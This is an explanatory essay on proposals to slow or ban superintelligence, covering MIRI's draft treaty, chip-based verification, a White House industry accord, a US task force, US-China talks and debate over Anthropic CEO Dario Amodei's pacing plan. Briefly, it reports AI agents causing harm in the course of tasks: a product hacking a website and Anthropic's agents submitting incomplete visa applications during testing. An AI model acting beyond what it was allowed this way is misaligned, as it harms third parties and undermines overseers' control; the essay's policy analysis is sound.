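In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The range of signatories is evidence that the concern is widely shared, but the statement includes no plan for enforcing a ban.

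The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to fill that gap the next month with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also ban research that made superintelligence easier to build or the treaty harder to verify. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing AI.

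Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be at a registered site. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run typically gets about 40% of that. Sixteen of them would therefore need about five years to reach the limit, which would give inspectors a reasonable amount of time to find anyone training on a smaller, unregistered group of chips.

MIRI is unusually direct about what treaty members could do if a country refused to stop a dangerous project. They could impose sanctions, and eventually resort to sabotage or force. These threats make the treaty more credible, but they bring back the danger of war over a false alarm. They might also deter some countries from joining.

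### Could anyone check?

Chips are the best thing to monitor because so few companies make them. A treaty body could begin with the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC. The largest training sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images.

A chip can also help to show where it is. An inspector's server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. A cheat can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer, because that would require a faster signal. Someone could still remove the chip's secret key and put it in another device, so the chip has to be hard to tamper with.

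Finding out what a chip is *doing* is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and inspectors repeat a small part of the run to check whether the fingerprint matches. A developer hiding a large run would have to invent a convincing record for all the time its chips were busy.

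Chinese developers complicate this because they use smuggled chips that don't appear on any honest register, and Huawei is making more of its own. Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect, because much of it consists of running a model repeatedly, which can look like serving customers. And a fixed compute limit gets weaker as methods improve. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run at the limit will achieve what would have taken nine times as much compute when the treaty began. A treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research, which is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.

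Existing methods could probably detect a secret project the size of a leading company's, but not every small one. That may be enough for a few years, if building superintelligence takes an enormous data centre.

### What governments have done

Governments have so far mostly agreed to talk. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's president, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Each company promised four layers of control:

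- monitoring of its models during training and deployment, to detect dangerous abilities and to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to receive the reports and see that someone fixes the problems

The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or single way of testing. The accord also doesn't limit what anyone may build. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes what may be its best feature, a sentence allowing that it might later make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations".

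On October 4, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Trump had ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The Force has 120 days to report, until around February 2027. The White House hasn't published its charter, but The Wall Street Journal and Politico saw a copy, according to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*. Under the charter, the Force must consider risks to banks, energy, water, transport, farming and emergency services, and whether the law should make laboratories report security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. It must also consider the harm that too much regulation could do.

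Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Ferguson as one of three vice chairs, so an official who distrusts the companies' request for an exemption will help write the recommendations. At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

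Clayton has taken a firmer line than the accord. He said in October that the government wants to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The New York Times had reported that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* explains that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. The government would learn more about the race from these reports, but they wouldn't slow it.

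Trump has ruled out going much further. On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI.

He and Xi Jinping did agree that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither side accepted any limit on its AI, but if an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese network, Beijing could use the channel to ask about the attack before retaliating.

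Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal regulations are in place. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei is instead asking for three bills on chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to verify their location. All three are aimed at China, but an international agreement would also need location checks.

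### Would China comply?

The United States has some room to slow down alone, but not enough for a long halt. In *America First*, mtslive points out that people think global coordination is necessary because they fear China would otherwise overtake the United States. If Chinese models are seven months behind, and American progress falls to half its current speed while China's stays the same, China would catch up in 14 months. If Chinese progress also slowed by a quarter, because its developers had fewer new American models to learn from, catching up would take 28 months.

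Amodei wants to enlarge that room with tighter chip controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres. This makes his third step harder, because Washington would be asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while trying to hold back its industry. Chinese state media have already described pacing as an attempt to hold China back.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a closed group of states will struggle with verification and legitimacy, and that an AI out of control would endanger members and outsiders alike. This is a strong reason to bring in other countries eventually, but a weaker reason not to begin with a coalition. American companies have most of the world's AI compute, so they can reduce much of the immediate danger before other countries sign.

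A full ban would require China's agreement. Beijing would have to fear losing control of superintelligence more than it feared American dominance, and believe that Washington likewise feared losing control more than Chinese dominance. Trump's remarks about brakes give Beijing little reason to believe that about Washington.

### Would rules protect the companies already ahead?

Ferguson suspects that the leading companies want regulations that keep out newcomers and an antitrust exemption that lets them cooperate with one another. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

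Regulation could favour large companies, because one with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up can't. But Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Its 60- to 90-day wait would favour companies that are catching up, since it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones, and those companies could use their own less advanced models immediately. A start-up would bear the burden only as it reached the frontier, where its models would be as dangerous as anyone else's.

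The exemption is the more suspicious of the two proposals. A law that set the limits would make it mostly unnecessary, because companies would not need to meet privately to decide how fast to compete.

### Could regulators do the job?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models one at a time is bound to fail, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future. They warn of "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous practices with official approval.

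Even good tests would miss some dangerous models. If regulators had a 90% chance of catching each one, and developers submitted ten, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one got through. Amodei's comparison with aviation isn't entirely reassuring either. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

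Embedded evaluators answer part of this objection, because they see how a company trains a model as well as how the model behaves in tests. METR has also shown that an outside evaluator can publicly disagree with the company hosting it. Regulators needn't predict everything if developers have to prove that their models are safe. But if Westover and Sheffield are right, no developer could prove that for a sufficiently capable model, so an honest regulator would have to refuse every application. A strict licensing system would then amount to a ban, which may be what they want.

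### Is pacing too weak?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Häggström himself thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 12 weeks, and the waits Amodei wants required by law would add only 12 to 18 months.

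Amodei could reply that 12 to 18 months is close to the extra year or two he hopes to gain. The 14-day delay is also an experiment and could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A country that can't yet check a 60-day wait can't check a permanent ban either, so enforcing the weaker measure first might train the inspectors and create the records that a stronger one would need.

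That reply holds only if there is time to strengthen the rules. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. If the critical level is two years away, governments could start with a short wait and lengthen it, but if it is six months away, they probably wouldn't agree in time on what counts as a frontier model.

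The companies may also not support the rules they describe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong safety laws, as he thinks it did in October by promoting a weak draft bill. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports that bill.
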